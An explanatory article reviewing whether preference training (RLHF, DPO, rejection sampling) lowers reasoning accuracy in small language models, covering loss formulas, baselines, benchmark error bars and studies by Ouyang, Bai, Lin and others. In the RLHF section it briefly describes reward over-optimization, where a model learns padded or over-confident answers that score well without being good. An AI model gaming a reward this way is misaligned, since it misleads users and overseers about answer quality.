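# Side effects of preference-based fine-tuning on reasoning accuracy in compact language models

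## How small models are trained on preferences and how a loss is measured

A language model is a neural network that predicts text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. Its size is its number of adjustable weights, or parameters, and compact models have up to about 8 billion. Developers usually turn such a model into an assistant in stages. They pretrain it on a large body of text, fine-tune it on example answers, and finally train it on judgements that one answer is better than another. This last stage, preference training, tends to make answers safer and easier to read. But it also changes the same network that does arithmetic and draws inferences, so it may affect how well a small model works through problems. Some studies find that accuracy falls, an effect researchers call the alignment tax. Others find that it stays the same or rises.

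Developers choose compact models mainly because they cost less to run. Each answer takes little computing power, and a laptop or phone can run the model without sending the user's data anywhere. Researchers also use them to save computing power. In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) worked with the 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA partly because a 7-billion-parameter model would have needed more. Small models can also benefit considerably from preference training. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) found that people preferred the answers of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained on human feedback, to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. This doesn't show that the smaller model's answers were more accurate, because people can prefer an answer that is wrong.

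### From predicting text to predicting preferences

In pretraining, the model reads text and adjusts its weights so as to give a higher probability to whatever token came next. Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Deciphered*, write the loss, the quantity that training pushes down, as an average over all the texts in the collection. A single text x contributes the amount

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pre}}(\theta; x) = -\sum_{t}\log \pi_\theta(x_t\mid x_{<t})$$

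Here θ is the model's weights, x_t is the token at position t, x_{<t} is the tokens before it, and π_θ is the probability the model assigns to the next token given the preceding ones. Pretraining gives the model broad knowledge, but its objective concerns the statistics of text, which are usually not what a user cares about. Chaudhari and colleagues call this an objective mismatch. Developers cannot simply train on the user's objective instead, because nobody has a formula for qualities such as whether a joke is funny.

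Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the simpler remedy. Developers collect prompts x with good answers y and apply the same loss again, counting only the tokens of the answer:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t}\log \pi_\theta(y_t\mid x, y_{<t})$$

The symbol y with the subscript "<t" means the part of the answer already written. The SFT data for InstructGPT contained about 13,000 prompts. The model learns to imitate the examples without anyone having to state what makes them good, but someone has to write them. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) note in *Direct Preference Optimization* that people's relative judgements of answers are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations.

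Preference data consists of such judgements. Ouyang and colleagues had paid labellers rank between four and nine answers to each of some 33,000 prompts, and used the rankings to fit a reward model, a network that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single score r. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2\mid x)=\frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}}=\sigma(r_1-r_2)$$

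The left-hand side is the probability that a person prefers answer y₁ to answer y₂, r₁ and r₂ are the scores of those answers, and σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1+e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability. Two answers with equal scores each win half the time, a lead of 1 wins 73% of the time, and a lead of 3 wins 95%. Only the difference counts, so adding the same amount to both scores changes nothing. To fit the reward model, one picks the weights φ that make the recorded choices most probable, which means minimising

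$$\mathcal{L}_R(\phi)=-\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\big[\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

where y_w is the answer that won, y_l the one that lost, and E an average over the data. Nothing in the formula refers to correctness. If labellers tend to pick a fluent solution with a slip in the third line over a clumsy one without, the reward model will learn to do so too. The labels are noisy besides: Ouyang and colleagues report that their labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

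Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then trains the language model to score well on the reward model. Its objective is

$$\max_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

The first term is the average reward of answers that the model itself writes. The second is the KL penalty, where π_ref is a fixed reference model, normally the SFT checkpoint (a checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one point in training). D_KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π_θ/π_ref) over the model's answers. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as the probabilities diverge. The coefficient β sets how strongly the objective penalises this divergence. Ouyang and colleagues optimised the objective with proximal policy optimization (PPO).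 In each round, the model answers a batch of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and the algorithm adjusts the weights by a limited amount to make the better-scoring answers more likely. They used about 31,000 prompts, without human answers.

The penalty is used because the reward model is only an approximation. A language model trained hard enough against any approximate score will find answers that score well without being good, such as padded or over-confident ones. Ouyang and colleagues give this problem, called reward over-optimization, as their reason for the penalty. Rafailov and colleagues add that the reward model is accurate only near the kind of answer it was fitted on, and that the penalty also stops the language model from collapsing onto a few high-scoring replies. The penalty compares the two models on the prompts used in training, so if few of those involve maths,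 it does little to keep the model's maths from changing.

### DPO, rejection sampling and LoRA

PPO is awkward to run. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, count four models that have to sit in memory at once, against two for direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that Rafailov and colleagues derived from the same objective. The derivation is short. For a single prompt, one can rearrange the RLHF objective as

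$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\beta\log Z(x)-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

$$\text{with}\quad \pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

Z(x) is the sum that makes the probabilities in π* add up to one, and it does not depend on the model π under training. Since a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when its two arguments match, the best possible model is π*: the reference model, reweighted towards answers with high reward. So far this is of little practical use, because Z(x) runs over every possible answer and nobody can compute it. But taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

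$$r(x,y)=\beta\,\big[\log\pi^*(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)+\log Z(x)\big]$$

and the Bradley-Terry formula needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. The term with Z(x) is the same in both and cancels. Put the model under training in the place of π*, ask for the weights that make the recorded choices most probable, and the DPO loss follows:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta)=-\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[h_\theta(y_w)-h_\theta(y_l)\big]\Big)\Big]$$

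$$\text{with}\quad h_\theta(y)=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

h_θ(y) is how much training has changed the log-probability of an answer from its value in the reference model. Training uses a fixed set of answer pairs, with no separate reward model and no sampling of new answers. Each update raises the probability of the winning answer relative to the losing one, and the updates are largest for pairs that the model still ranks incorrectly. Because the loss depends only on the difference between the two answers' h_θ values, it can fall while both answers become less likely, an effect called likelihood displacement.

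Rejection sampling, which Lin and colleagues used for most of their experiments, is simpler still. In each round, the current model generates n answers to every prompt in a batch, a reward model scores them, and the highest-scoring answer to each prompt goes into a small training set. Ordinary fine-tuning on that set produces the model for the next round, so the pressure towards high reward comes only from selecting the answers.

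All these methods can update every weight or only a few. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) keeps each original weight matrix W fixed, adds the product of two thin matrices to it, giving W + BA, and trains only B and A. A square matrix with 4,096 rows holds 16.8 million numbers; with a rank of 8 (the width of B), the two added matrices hold 65,536 in total. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (Yuan, 2026) describes a recent small-scale example. Yuan attached LoRA matrices amounting to 0.034% of the model's weights to Qwen3.5-4B, ran SFT on 862 examples from the field of company filings, and then ran DPO on 549 preference pairs for 180 steps, with the frozen SFT version as the reference model. The loss also included an SFT term on the winning answers to keep their probability up.

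### Loss compared with what?

To measure an alignment tax, one scores the model on some test of ability before and after the training in question and subtracts:

$$\Delta = S_{\text{after}}-S_{\text{before}}$$

A negative Δ is a tax of that size, but the value of Δ depends on which checkpoint counts as "before". In an invented example, a base model scores 40% on a maths test after pretraining, 45% after SFT, and 42% after DPO. Δ is correctly calculated as −3 points, a loss, against the SFT checkpoint and as +2 points, a gain, against the base model.

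Papers differ in which of these two baselines they use. Ouyang and colleagues describe their alignment tax as a fall relative to GPT-3, the base model. Lin and colleagues describe their procedure as similar but subtract the SFT model's score, and Xiao and colleagues also define the tax against an SFT model. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) uses the pretrained model and subtracts in the opposite order, so a positive number is a loss; by that measure, the invented model's result would be −2. The SFT checkpoint is the right comparison for anyone deciding whether to add a preference stage to a model that already follows instructions. Comparing with the base model tests whether assistant training as a whole was worthwhile, but gains from an earlier stage can hide a loss in the last one.

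Some experiments fit neither pattern. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, started every method separately from a version of Qwen2.5 that already followed instructions, so DPO was an alternative to Li's SFT rather than a later step. The 1.5-billion-parameter model began at 31.2% on the maths benchmark GSM8K and reached 54.4% with SFT and 49.1% with DPO. DPO therefore gained about 18 points. It finished about 5 points below SFT, but this gap is not a loss caused by DPO, because the DPO model had not gone through Li's SFT first.

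*The Alignment Tax* (2026) also uses the term for a loss of variety, in which an aligned model gives much the same answer each time it is asked the same question. This matters for calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. Of the answers a well-calibrated model gives with 80% confidence, about 80% are correct. A common way to estimate confidence is to sample several answers and see how far they agree, but this stops working if the samples agree whether they are right or wrong. *The Alignment Tax* recommends drawing ten answers per question and distrusting the method if all ten amount to the same answer on more than 5% of questions. From here on, alignment tax always means a fall in a score.

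### What the benchmarks test

Studies of the alignment tax use a fairly small set of public tests that vary considerably in how much reasoning they require.

| Benchmark | Typical question | Marking | Multi-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | School word problem that takes two to eight steps | Final number must match | Yes |
| MATH | Competition mathematics problem | Final answer must match | Yes |
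| DROP | Question on a passage that calls for counting, adding or comparing | Word overlap with the reference answer | In part |
| SQuAD | Question on a passage that the text answers directly, or not at all | Word overlap with the reference answer | No |
| HellaSwag | Choice of the likeliest ending for a short description | Share correct | No |
| ARC | School science question with a few options | Share correct | Little |
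| TruthfulQA | Question that invites a common false belief | Ratings of truth and informativeness | No |

GSM8K is the benchmark that recurs most. For *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) had people write 8,500 problems that a bright middle school student could solve. In one of them, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them among 16 people. The solver has to work out that she has eight dozen cookies, that this makes 96, and that each person gets 6, and a mistake at any step makes the answer wrong. When Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned a 6-billion-parameter model to give the final number without writing out the steps, its score dropped from 20.6% to 5.2%. A stage of training that disturbs how a model sets out its working could therefore lower its GSM8K score a lot but barely change its score on HellaSwag, which requires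 no working, and a study that averages the two would report a loss somewhere in between.

The standard for a good score on GSM8K has risen a great deal. In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues extrapolated that plain fine-tuning would need a model of 10^16 parameters to reach 80%. *TinyGSM* (2023) reported 81.5% for a model of 1.3 billion parameters trained on synthetic problems. More recently, *On-Policy Self-Training* (2026) gives about 81% for Gemma 4 E2B, a small Google model, when it reasons before answering, and *Is Human-Readable Text Necessary for Effective LLM Fine-Tuning?* (2026) gives about 94% for a fine-tuned Qwen3-8B. Near 94%, the test can barely distinguish good models from better ones, and a 2-point drop means a third more wrong answers, compared with 4% more for the same drop from 50%.

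The way answers are scored can create an apparent loss of accuracy when a model's ability has not changed, or hide a real loss. Li's 3-billion-parameter starting model scored 10.7% on GSM8K when its answer had to appear in exactly the expected form, and 62.9% when the scoring program could search the response for the number. Training that taught this model only the expected form could therefore raise its score by about 50 points. In Yuan's experiment, a change in form lowered the score instead. Partway through DPO, accuracy at extracting details from company filings appeared to fall to about 62% because the model had begun to write "1" where the answer key had "Item 1". With both forms accepted, accuracy was about 99%.

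### How large a difference has to be

A benchmark is a sample of the questions one might have asked, and another sample would have given a slightly different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the arithmetic. If a model answers a share p of n independent questions correctly, the standard error of its score, roughly the typical distance between the measured value and the true one, is

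$$SE=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, so a score near 50% has a standard error of √(0.25/1319), or about 1.4 percentage points. For the difference between two scores measured independently, the errors combine as SE² = SE₁² + SE₂², which gives about 1.9 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 3.8 points, either way. In the invented case above, the drop from 45% to 42% would be compatible with anything from a loss of 6.8 points to a gain of 0.8. The standard error is smaller for scores near 100%, and for a single score of 94% it is below 0.7 points.

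Both checkpoints answer the same questions, so comparing them question by question gives a more precise estimate of the loss without further testing. Most questions are easy for both or hard for both, and the change shows up only where the two disagree. Suppose that, out of 1,319 questions, the SFT model alone gets 182 right and the DPO model alone gets 142. The difference is 40 questions, the same 3 points as before, but Miller's formula for paired scores gives a standard error of about 1.4 points instead of 1.9. The interval runs from a loss of 5.7 points to one of 0.4, so the loss is distinguishable from zero. Published papers often report only the two averages, which prevents readers from doing this calculation.

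Even with paired comparisons, GSM8K can't reliably detect small losses. In Miller's worked example, a test needs about 970 questions to detect a 3-point difference four times out of five. That example assumes smooth scores taken from the model's probabilities, which vary less than right-or-wrong marks. With the disagreements assumed above, the same formula gives about 2,100 questions, more than GSM8K has.

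In DROP, a reading test, several questions share one passage, so a model that misreads the passage may get them all wrong. The questions are therefore not independent, and accounting for this tripled the standard error in Miller's data, from 0.44 to 1.34 points. Scores on very small tests are even less precise. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, re-ran nine models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on mathematics tests, changing only the random seed used to sample answers. Scores had standard deviations of 5 to 15 points, with the largest on tests of 30 or 40 questions. Moving the same model to different hardware shifted its score on a 30-question test by as much as 8 points. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend averaging at least ten runs on tests of that size.

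Training itself is a separate source of noise. A seed also fixes the order of the training data and the starting values of any new weights, so two runs of the same recipe with different seeds produce different models. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, trained one configuration three times and got 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4% on the same 1,000 questions. That spread was larger than any of the differences between recipes they had been trying to explain. Their models use about 4 billion parameters per token but contain 20 to 36 billion, so they are not compact, and three runs are too few to show how often such a low score occurs. Li's results for DPO on GSM8K vary less, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points at 1.5 billion parameters over three seeds and 2.0 points at 3 billion over two. For LoRA on the 0.8-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, *Fine-tuning Multi-modal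 LLMs with ART* (2026) reports 0.9 to 1.6 points on a group of tasks that includes GSM8K and DROP. *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), where AI agents designed the training for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, reports mostly 1 to 3 points, but 5.6 in one set of maths results.

Pairing the questions helps test whether two particular checkpoints differ, but finding out whether the recipe causes the difference requires several training runs. If single runs have a standard deviation of 2 points, this variation adds a standard error of 2.8 points to the difference between one run of each recipe. Averaging eight runs of each reduces that to 1 point. Changing the seed must also change the training run. Li had to repeat many experiments after discovering that a fault in the data-loading code had made runs with different seeds identical, so that a spread of zero looked like perfect stability.

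Showing that a model kept its ability requires an equivalence test, which assumes a meaningful change unless the data show otherwise. Finding no significant loss is not enough, because a small, noisy experiment will seldom detect one. Yuan set a margin of 5 points in advance, trained with eight seeds, and counted ability as preserved only if the 90% confidence interval for the change fell entirely within that margin. The extraction task passed, with an average change of −0.55 points from the SFT checkpoint. A second task, writing structured commands for a software tool, lost 3.5 points on average and failed because the interval across questions extended beyond 5 points.

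## The case that small models lose ability under preference training

One explanation of the alignment tax is that preference training changes weights the model also uses for other skills. On this account, a large network has enough spare capacity to learn the new behaviour without disturbing much of what it already does, while a small one has to reuse weights that other skills depend on. If this is right, the loss comes mainly from the model's size, and compact models should lose some accuracy whichever preference-training algorithm is used.

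Researchers call this kind of damage catastrophic forgetting: training on a new task makes a network worse at an earlier one. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* treats the alignment tax as a case of it. A benchmark score usually gives no gradient for training to follow, so the method there uses a smooth loss on the old tasks as a substitute. Write L_old for such a loss, L_pref for the preference loss and η for the learning rate. A small training step changes the weights by −η∇L_pref, where ∇ marks the gradient, the direction in which a loss rises fastest. To a first approximation, the step changes the old loss by

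$$\Delta L_{\text{old}}\approx-\eta\,\nabla L_{\text{old}}\cdot\nabla L_{\text{pref}}$$

The old tasks improve if the two gradients point the same way and are unaffected if the gradients are at right angles. If the gradients point in opposing directions, their dot product is negative and the loss on the old tasks rises, which is called forgetting.

This formula does not include model size, so the case that small models lose more ability also depends on the claim that opposing gradients are more common or more severe when two objectives share fewer weights. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) cite earlier findings that larger models fine-tune more effectively and forget less, and they report a similar pattern in their own reward models. When they gave harmlessness examples ten times their normal weight,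 accuracy at judging helpfulness fell by 7.4% in a 13-million-parameter model and by 1.5% in a 52-billion-parameter one.

### A prompt that lowered small models' coding scores

The first evidence of a size effect came from an experiment without preference training. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) wrote 14 imaginary conversations, about 4,600 words in all, in which an assistant is always polite, helpful and accurate. They compared models' test scores with and without these conversations as a prompt before the questions. The models were Anthropic's, in seven sizes from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, and the team used versions with extra training on Python for the coding tests. One coding test, HumanEval, gives the model the first line of a function and a description of what it should do, then runs the code the model writes.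 The team adapted the other, QuixBugs, to the same format. On both, the smaller models did significantly worse with the prompt, while the 13- and 52-billion-parameter models did better.

Askell and colleagues suggest that the prompt "confuses" smaller models. The cause can't be forgetting, because the weights were the same with and without the prompt. A small model may do worse on a programming problem when it follows thousands of words of unrelated dialogue. The prompted condition also presented each problem as a request from a human to an assistant, so two things changed at once. The result fits the idea that small models have little spare capacity, but it isn't evidence of what retraining does to them.

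The size effect also depended on the task. On Lambada, where the model must supply the last word of a passage, the prompt lowered scores slightly, and the drop had no clear relation to model size. Changes to the passage formatting affected scores much more than the prompt did.

Askell and colleagues also built the prompt's effect into the weights, a procedure they call context distillation. They fine-tuned a model to give, without the prompt, the same next-token probabilities that the original model gave with it. This too slightly reduced accuracy on Lambada. They warned that the prompt's small effect on large models did not mean that more intensive alignment training would leave performance unchanged.

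### Losses below about 10 billion parameters

Bai and colleagues, many of whom had worked on the earlier study, carried out that more intensive training. They applied RLHF with PPO to models of seven sizes, again from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, and compared them with the pretrained models. Their headline result is an average over seven benchmarks:

- MMLU, multiple-choice exam questions on many academic and professional subjects
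- Lambada
- HellaSwag
- OpenBookQA, elementary science questions
- ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge, the two halves of ARC
- TriviaQA, general-knowledge questions

When prompts contained no worked examples, RLHF lowered the average score of small models and raised it at 13 and 52 billion parameters. When prompts included a few examples, the two largest models scored about the same as before RLHF. Bai and colleagues call the smaller models' losses "severe", but they plot the scores as curves and don't state how many points the models lost. They put the dividing line at about 10 billion parameters. Their series has no model between roughly 3 and 13 billion, so they could have drawn the line almost anywhere in that range, which includes the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models that many developers now use.

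Coding scores also fell for small models and rose for large ones. The team took models with extra training on Python, gave them RLHF on ordinary conversations with almost no code, and tested them on HumanEval. The team left out the 3-billion-parameter model because its training was unstable, so the comparison lacks the compact model closest to the size at which scores began to improve.

Two details suggest that the large models gained mainly in responding to a question as posed, and less in underlying ability. Their advantage disappeared when the base models were given worked examples, and on HumanEval, prompting a base code model suitably worked slightly better than RLHF. TriviaQA, which mostly tests recall of facts, was an exception to the general gain, since RLHF did not help even the largest models there. Small size can hardly explain why a model with 52 billion parameters failed to improve.

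The preference data also matched the large models' answers better than the small models'. Almost all of it compared answers written by 52-billion-parameter models, so the reward models had seen few answers like those of a small model. Bai and colleagues mention this as a possible reason for the small models' losses. Still, even for models more than fifty times smaller than the largest, people preferred the answers given after RLHF to those given before. These models became more pleasing while their benchmark scores fell, as the capacity argument predicts, but a reward model that judges a small model's answers less accurately could produce the same pattern.

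Bai and colleagues also found smaller models harder to train stably and had to stop some runs early. They set the KL penalty coefficient at 0.001, low enough that they thought the penalty might be unnecessary, so almost nothing in the objective kept a model near its starting point. Lin and colleagues later found that their 3-billion-parameter model collapsed during PPO when they set the coefficient below 0.05, but the two coefficients are hard to compare because the teams' reward scales differ. A weak penalty may do little harm to a large model but a lot to a small one, in which case the loss of ability depends on both model size and training recipe.

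The test format may also have widened the contrast between large and small models. Bai and colleagues listed the options explicitly in multiple-choice questions, which tended to raise large models' scores and lower small models' scores. RLHF also concentrates a model's probability on fewer answers. They warn that this can make a rigidly formatted test unreliable, because the model may have become unlikely to write any of the answers the test accepts.

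In the training curves, a given change in output probabilities raised a small model's reward about as much as a large one's. For much of training, reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and the curves for models of all sizes trained against the same reward model were roughly parallel. This does not support the version of the capacity argument in which a small model has to change more than a large one for the same increase in reward. If small models lose more ability, the likelier reason is that each unit of change does more damage to their other skills.

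For a developer deciding whether to add preference training to an SFT model, the main problem with Bai and colleagues' result is its baseline. They used no SFT stage and began RLHF from context-distilled models, which they had trained to match the predictions of a 52-billion-parameter model that was given the prompt. They measured the loss from the pretrained model to the end of RLHF, so it includes any loss from distillation. A small model already trained on thousands of example answers enters RLHF in a different state and might lose more or less.

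### A loss measured after SFT

Lin and colleagues measured the loss of ability relative to an SFT checkpoint. They fine-tuned the 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA for one pass over ShareGPT, a collection of conversations between users and ChatGPT. They then trained it by rejection sampling for up to ten rounds on prompts from the helpfulness and harmlessness data of Bai and colleagues. Each round used 2,048 prompts with 32 answers to each, so ten rounds produced about 655,000 answers, and about 20,000 of these were used for training.

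They followed three groups of tasks as the reward rose. Reading comprehension (SQuAD and DROP) and French-to-English translation fell throughout. Common-sense accuracy, measured with ARC, RACE (reading questions from English exams) and PIQA (questions about everyday physical tasks), first rose and then fell. They show these changes as curves and give no table of losses in points. Because common-sense accuracy rose before it fell, the sign of the alignment tax can depend on when training stops. With the same model, data and algorithm, a team that stopped after a few rounds could report a gain, while a team that stopped after ten could report a smaller gain or a loss.

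Lin and colleagues call the alignment tax catastrophic forgetting. The steady fall in translation performance fits that description, since training on English conversations does little to maintain a model's French. Mixing the weights from before and after preference training recovered some of the lost ability, which also fits. The early rise in common-sense accuracy does not fit, because the new training at first improved an old skill, or at least helped the model show it.

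Preference training could also have lowered the reading scores by making the model wordier, without affecting its understanding. Both reading tests use a measure called F1, which scores word overlap with a reference answer. If the reference is "1912" and the model replies "It sank in 1912", the reply includes the whole reference, but only one of its four words matches, so F1 is 0.4 instead of 1. Word overlap alone cannot show whether a lower score comes from wordier answers or weaker understanding.

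This experiment is good evidence that a small model can lose benchmark performance when preference training follows SFT, but weak evidence that the model's size is the cause. The main measurements come from models of one size, and the team's work on 7-billion-parameter models mostly concerned remedies. A direct test would give the same preference training to SFT models of several sizes from one family and measure how much each changes from its own SFT checkpoint. Bai and colleagues compared different sizes without an SFT stage, and Lin and colleagues used SFT models of only one size.

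Both studies also lack a separate score for multi-step mathematics. MMLU includes mathematics questions, many of which take several steps, but Bai and colleagues report only a score for the whole test. The closest test Lin and colleagues used is DROP, which they group with SQuAD. HumanEval requires several steps of reasoning to write a function, but the models Bai and colleagues tested on it had special training in code. The two best-known studies therefore do not show how RLHF after SFT affects a small model's ability to solve problems like those in GSM8K.

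### When a loss is unavoidable

*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the safety tax as a loss of general performance that fine-tuning on safety data will "inevitably" cause, and cites the results of Lin and colleagues in support. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), another survey, interprets the evidence more cautiously and favours measuring safety, preference and task performance together over assuming that some loss must occur. Experiments alone cannot establish that the loss is inevitable, because an untried training recipe might avoid it. A mathematical proof can establish inevitability, but only under the assumptions of the proof.

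*What Is the Alignment Tax?* (Young, 2026) gives such a proof. At each layer, a language model represents the text so far as a list of d numbers, or a point in d-dimensional space, where d is the model's width. Young assumes that safety corresponds to one direction in this space and each skill to another, and that moving the point along a direction increases the corresponding safety or skill. Alignment training moves the point by a displacement δ whose length is at most B. The KL penalty imposes this limit, because for small displacements the KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the distance moved.

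Let v be the safety direction, c the direction of one skill, both of length 1, and α the angle between them. The gain in safety is ΔS = v·δ and the change in the skill is ΔC = c·δ. Young proves that the largest possible gain in safety for a given change in the skill is

$$\Delta S=\Delta C\cos\alpha+\sin\alpha\,\sqrt{B^2-\Delta C^2}$$

and that some displacement always achieves it. With ΔC set to zero, the formula gives B sin α, the most safety one can add while leaving the skill unchanged. The largest gain of all is B. To reach it, the displacement has to go straight along v, which changes the skill by B cos α. A loss is therefore unavoidable when the angle is more than 90 degrees and the developer wants a safety gain greater than B sin α. Young also defines a tax rate τ, which for a single skill is cos²α.

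| Angle α | Tax rate τ | Safety gain with the skill unchanged | Change in the skill at the largest safety gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 0 | +B |
| 60° | 0.25 | 0.87B | +0.50B |
| 90° | 0 | B | 0 |
| 120° | 0.25 | 0.87B | −0.50B |
| 180° | 1 | 0 | −B |

At 120 degrees, most of the possible safety gain comes with no loss of ability, but the last part causes a large loss. A developer who accepts 95% of the maximum gain cuts the loss from 0.50B to about 0.20B. Lin and colleagues found a similar pattern, in which losses grew as they pushed the reward higher.

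The table also shows a weakness in the tax rate, which squares the cosine and so loses its sign. The rate is 0.25 at both 60 and 120 degrees, although the skill improves at 60 and deteriorates at 120. At an angle of zero, the formula reduces to ΔS = ΔC, so safety and skill rise together, although Young describes this case as an unavoidable trade-off. A high tax rate shows that safety and a skill are strongly connected, but whether the connection is harmful depends on the sign of the cosine.

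Young's treatment of width comes closest to an exact version of the capacity argument. A model represents more features than it has dimensions, so even unrelated ones must overlap a little. If their directions are random, the squared cosine between any two of them averages 1/d. With m′ skills that have no real connection to safety, the expected tax rate is approximately

$$\tau\approx\tau_0+\frac{m'}{d}$$

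where τ₀ comes from skills that do have a real connection, and the second term comes only from packing features into a limited space. In Anthropic's series, the width is 128 times the number of layers, which makes it 512 for the 13-million-parameter model and 8,192 for the largest. For 100 unrelated skills, a number chosen for illustration, the packing term would be about 0.20 in the smallest model and 0.01 in the largest. Making the model wider does not reduce τ₀. Young's example is persuasive writing, which draws on the same understanding of a reader as manipulation does, so that training against one may weaken the other at any size.

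The result depends on several assumptions. If the number of unrelated skills grows in proportion to the width, the packing term does not shrink. Young acknowledges that real models learn structured features instead of packing them randomly, that safety may not correspond to a single direction, and that the analysis holds only for small displacements. The training curves of Bai and colleagues offer some support for assuming small displacements, because a reward proportional to the square root of the KL divergence would be expected if RLHF moved the model only a short way.

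Even if all the assumptions hold, the packing term does not explain why small models would lose accuracy on average. A random direction is as likely to lie at 60 degrees to the safety direction as at 120, so accidental overlaps should improve about as many skills as they harm. Small models' scores would move further in both directions, but the average over seven benchmarks should stay roughly the same, whereas Bai and colleagues found that it fell. One possible reason is curvature, which a theory that assumes linear effects leaves out. If pretraining has already brought a skill close to its best level, a move in almost any direction will lower it.

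Young reports no experiments but proposes measuring the drop in score on each task in models of different widths from the same family. A drop that shrinks as width increases would come from accidental overlap between the skill and safety, while one that levels off would reflect a real connection. Recording gains as well as drops would also show whether small models' scores fall on average or only vary more.

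## The case that the training recipe causes the loss and can remove it

A rival explanation attributes the alignment tax to the training recipe: what the model trains on, for how long, and how far its weights move. If the model is simply forgetting skills that the new data doesn't exercise, developers can prevent the loss by mixing old training data back in, or repair it afterwards by moving the weights part of the way back. A compact model would then need a better recipe, and its size would matter much less.

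Changing the training recipe while holding model size fixed can test whether the recipe causes the loss. The most detailed early results of this kind come from the smallest InstructGPT model.

### Four versions of a 1.3-billion-parameter model

Ouyang and colleagues scored four versions of this model: the GPT-3 base model, an SFT model, one trained with PPO, and one trained with PPO while it continued to learn from pretraining text. These are the scores when each prompt included a few worked examples. BLEU measures the overlap of word sequences with a reference translation.

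| Test | Base | SFT | PPO | PPO with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (F1) | 58.86 | 46.62 | 48.11 | 58.33 |
| DROP (F1) | 25.43 | 23.84 | 21.61 | 23.89 |
| French to English (BLEU) | 31.37 | 24.73 | 21.65 | 27.67 |
| HellaSwag (% correct) | 55.0 | 51.6 | 53.0 | 55.9 |

With PPO alone, the model scored 10.8 points below the base model on SQuAD. Adding pretraining text recovered all but half a point of that loss and about 60% of the losses on DROP and translation, and it raised the HellaSwag score slightly above the base model's. SQuAD has 11,873 questions, so a 10-point difference is far larger than the sampling error. The DROP differences of about 2 points are less certain because its questions share passages.

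Most of the SQuAD loss already appears in the SFT column, where the score is 12.2 points below the base. Training a small model to imitate example answers can therefore greatly reduce its benchmark performance before preference training begins. *The Fine-Tuning Trap* (2026) reports that full fine-tuning, which updates every weight, lowered maths scores in models with fewer than 300 million parameters. Under the capacity argument, models that small should also suffer the most damage, so the result fits either explanation.

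In the table, the PPO model scores 1.5 points higher on SQuAD than the SFT model, but PPO did not start from that SFT model. Ouyang and colleagues trained the SFT model in the table for 16 passes over the example answers. Its loss on held-out examples began to rise after the first pass, but they continued because the results got higher reward model scores and their labellers preferred them. For PPO they prepared a different checkpoint, with two passes, about half the learning rate and 10% pretraining data mixed in. The table has no column for this checkpoint, so subtracting its columns doesn't isolate the effect of preference training.

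A longer training run gives some idea of what the missing column would contain. Ouyang and colleagues trained the 1.3-billion-parameter model with PPO and pretraining text for 512,000 episodes (an episode is one answer to one prompt), twice the usual number, with three random seeds. On SQuAD and DROP, the model started above GPT-3 and drifted to slightly below it. So the checkpoint given to PPO had apparently lost nothing on these two tests, and the decline happened during the preference stage. If that also holds with worked examples in the prompt, PPO without the pretraining text lowered the model's SQuAD score by more than 10.8 points from its true starting point.

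The two SFT checkpoints are good evidence that the recipe matters. Both came from the same 1.3-billion-parameter base model and the same example answers, yet one scored 12 points below the base on SQuAD and the other apparently scored above it. Model size therefore can't explain the gap. The number of passes, the learning rate and the data mix all differed, so it is unclear which mattered most.

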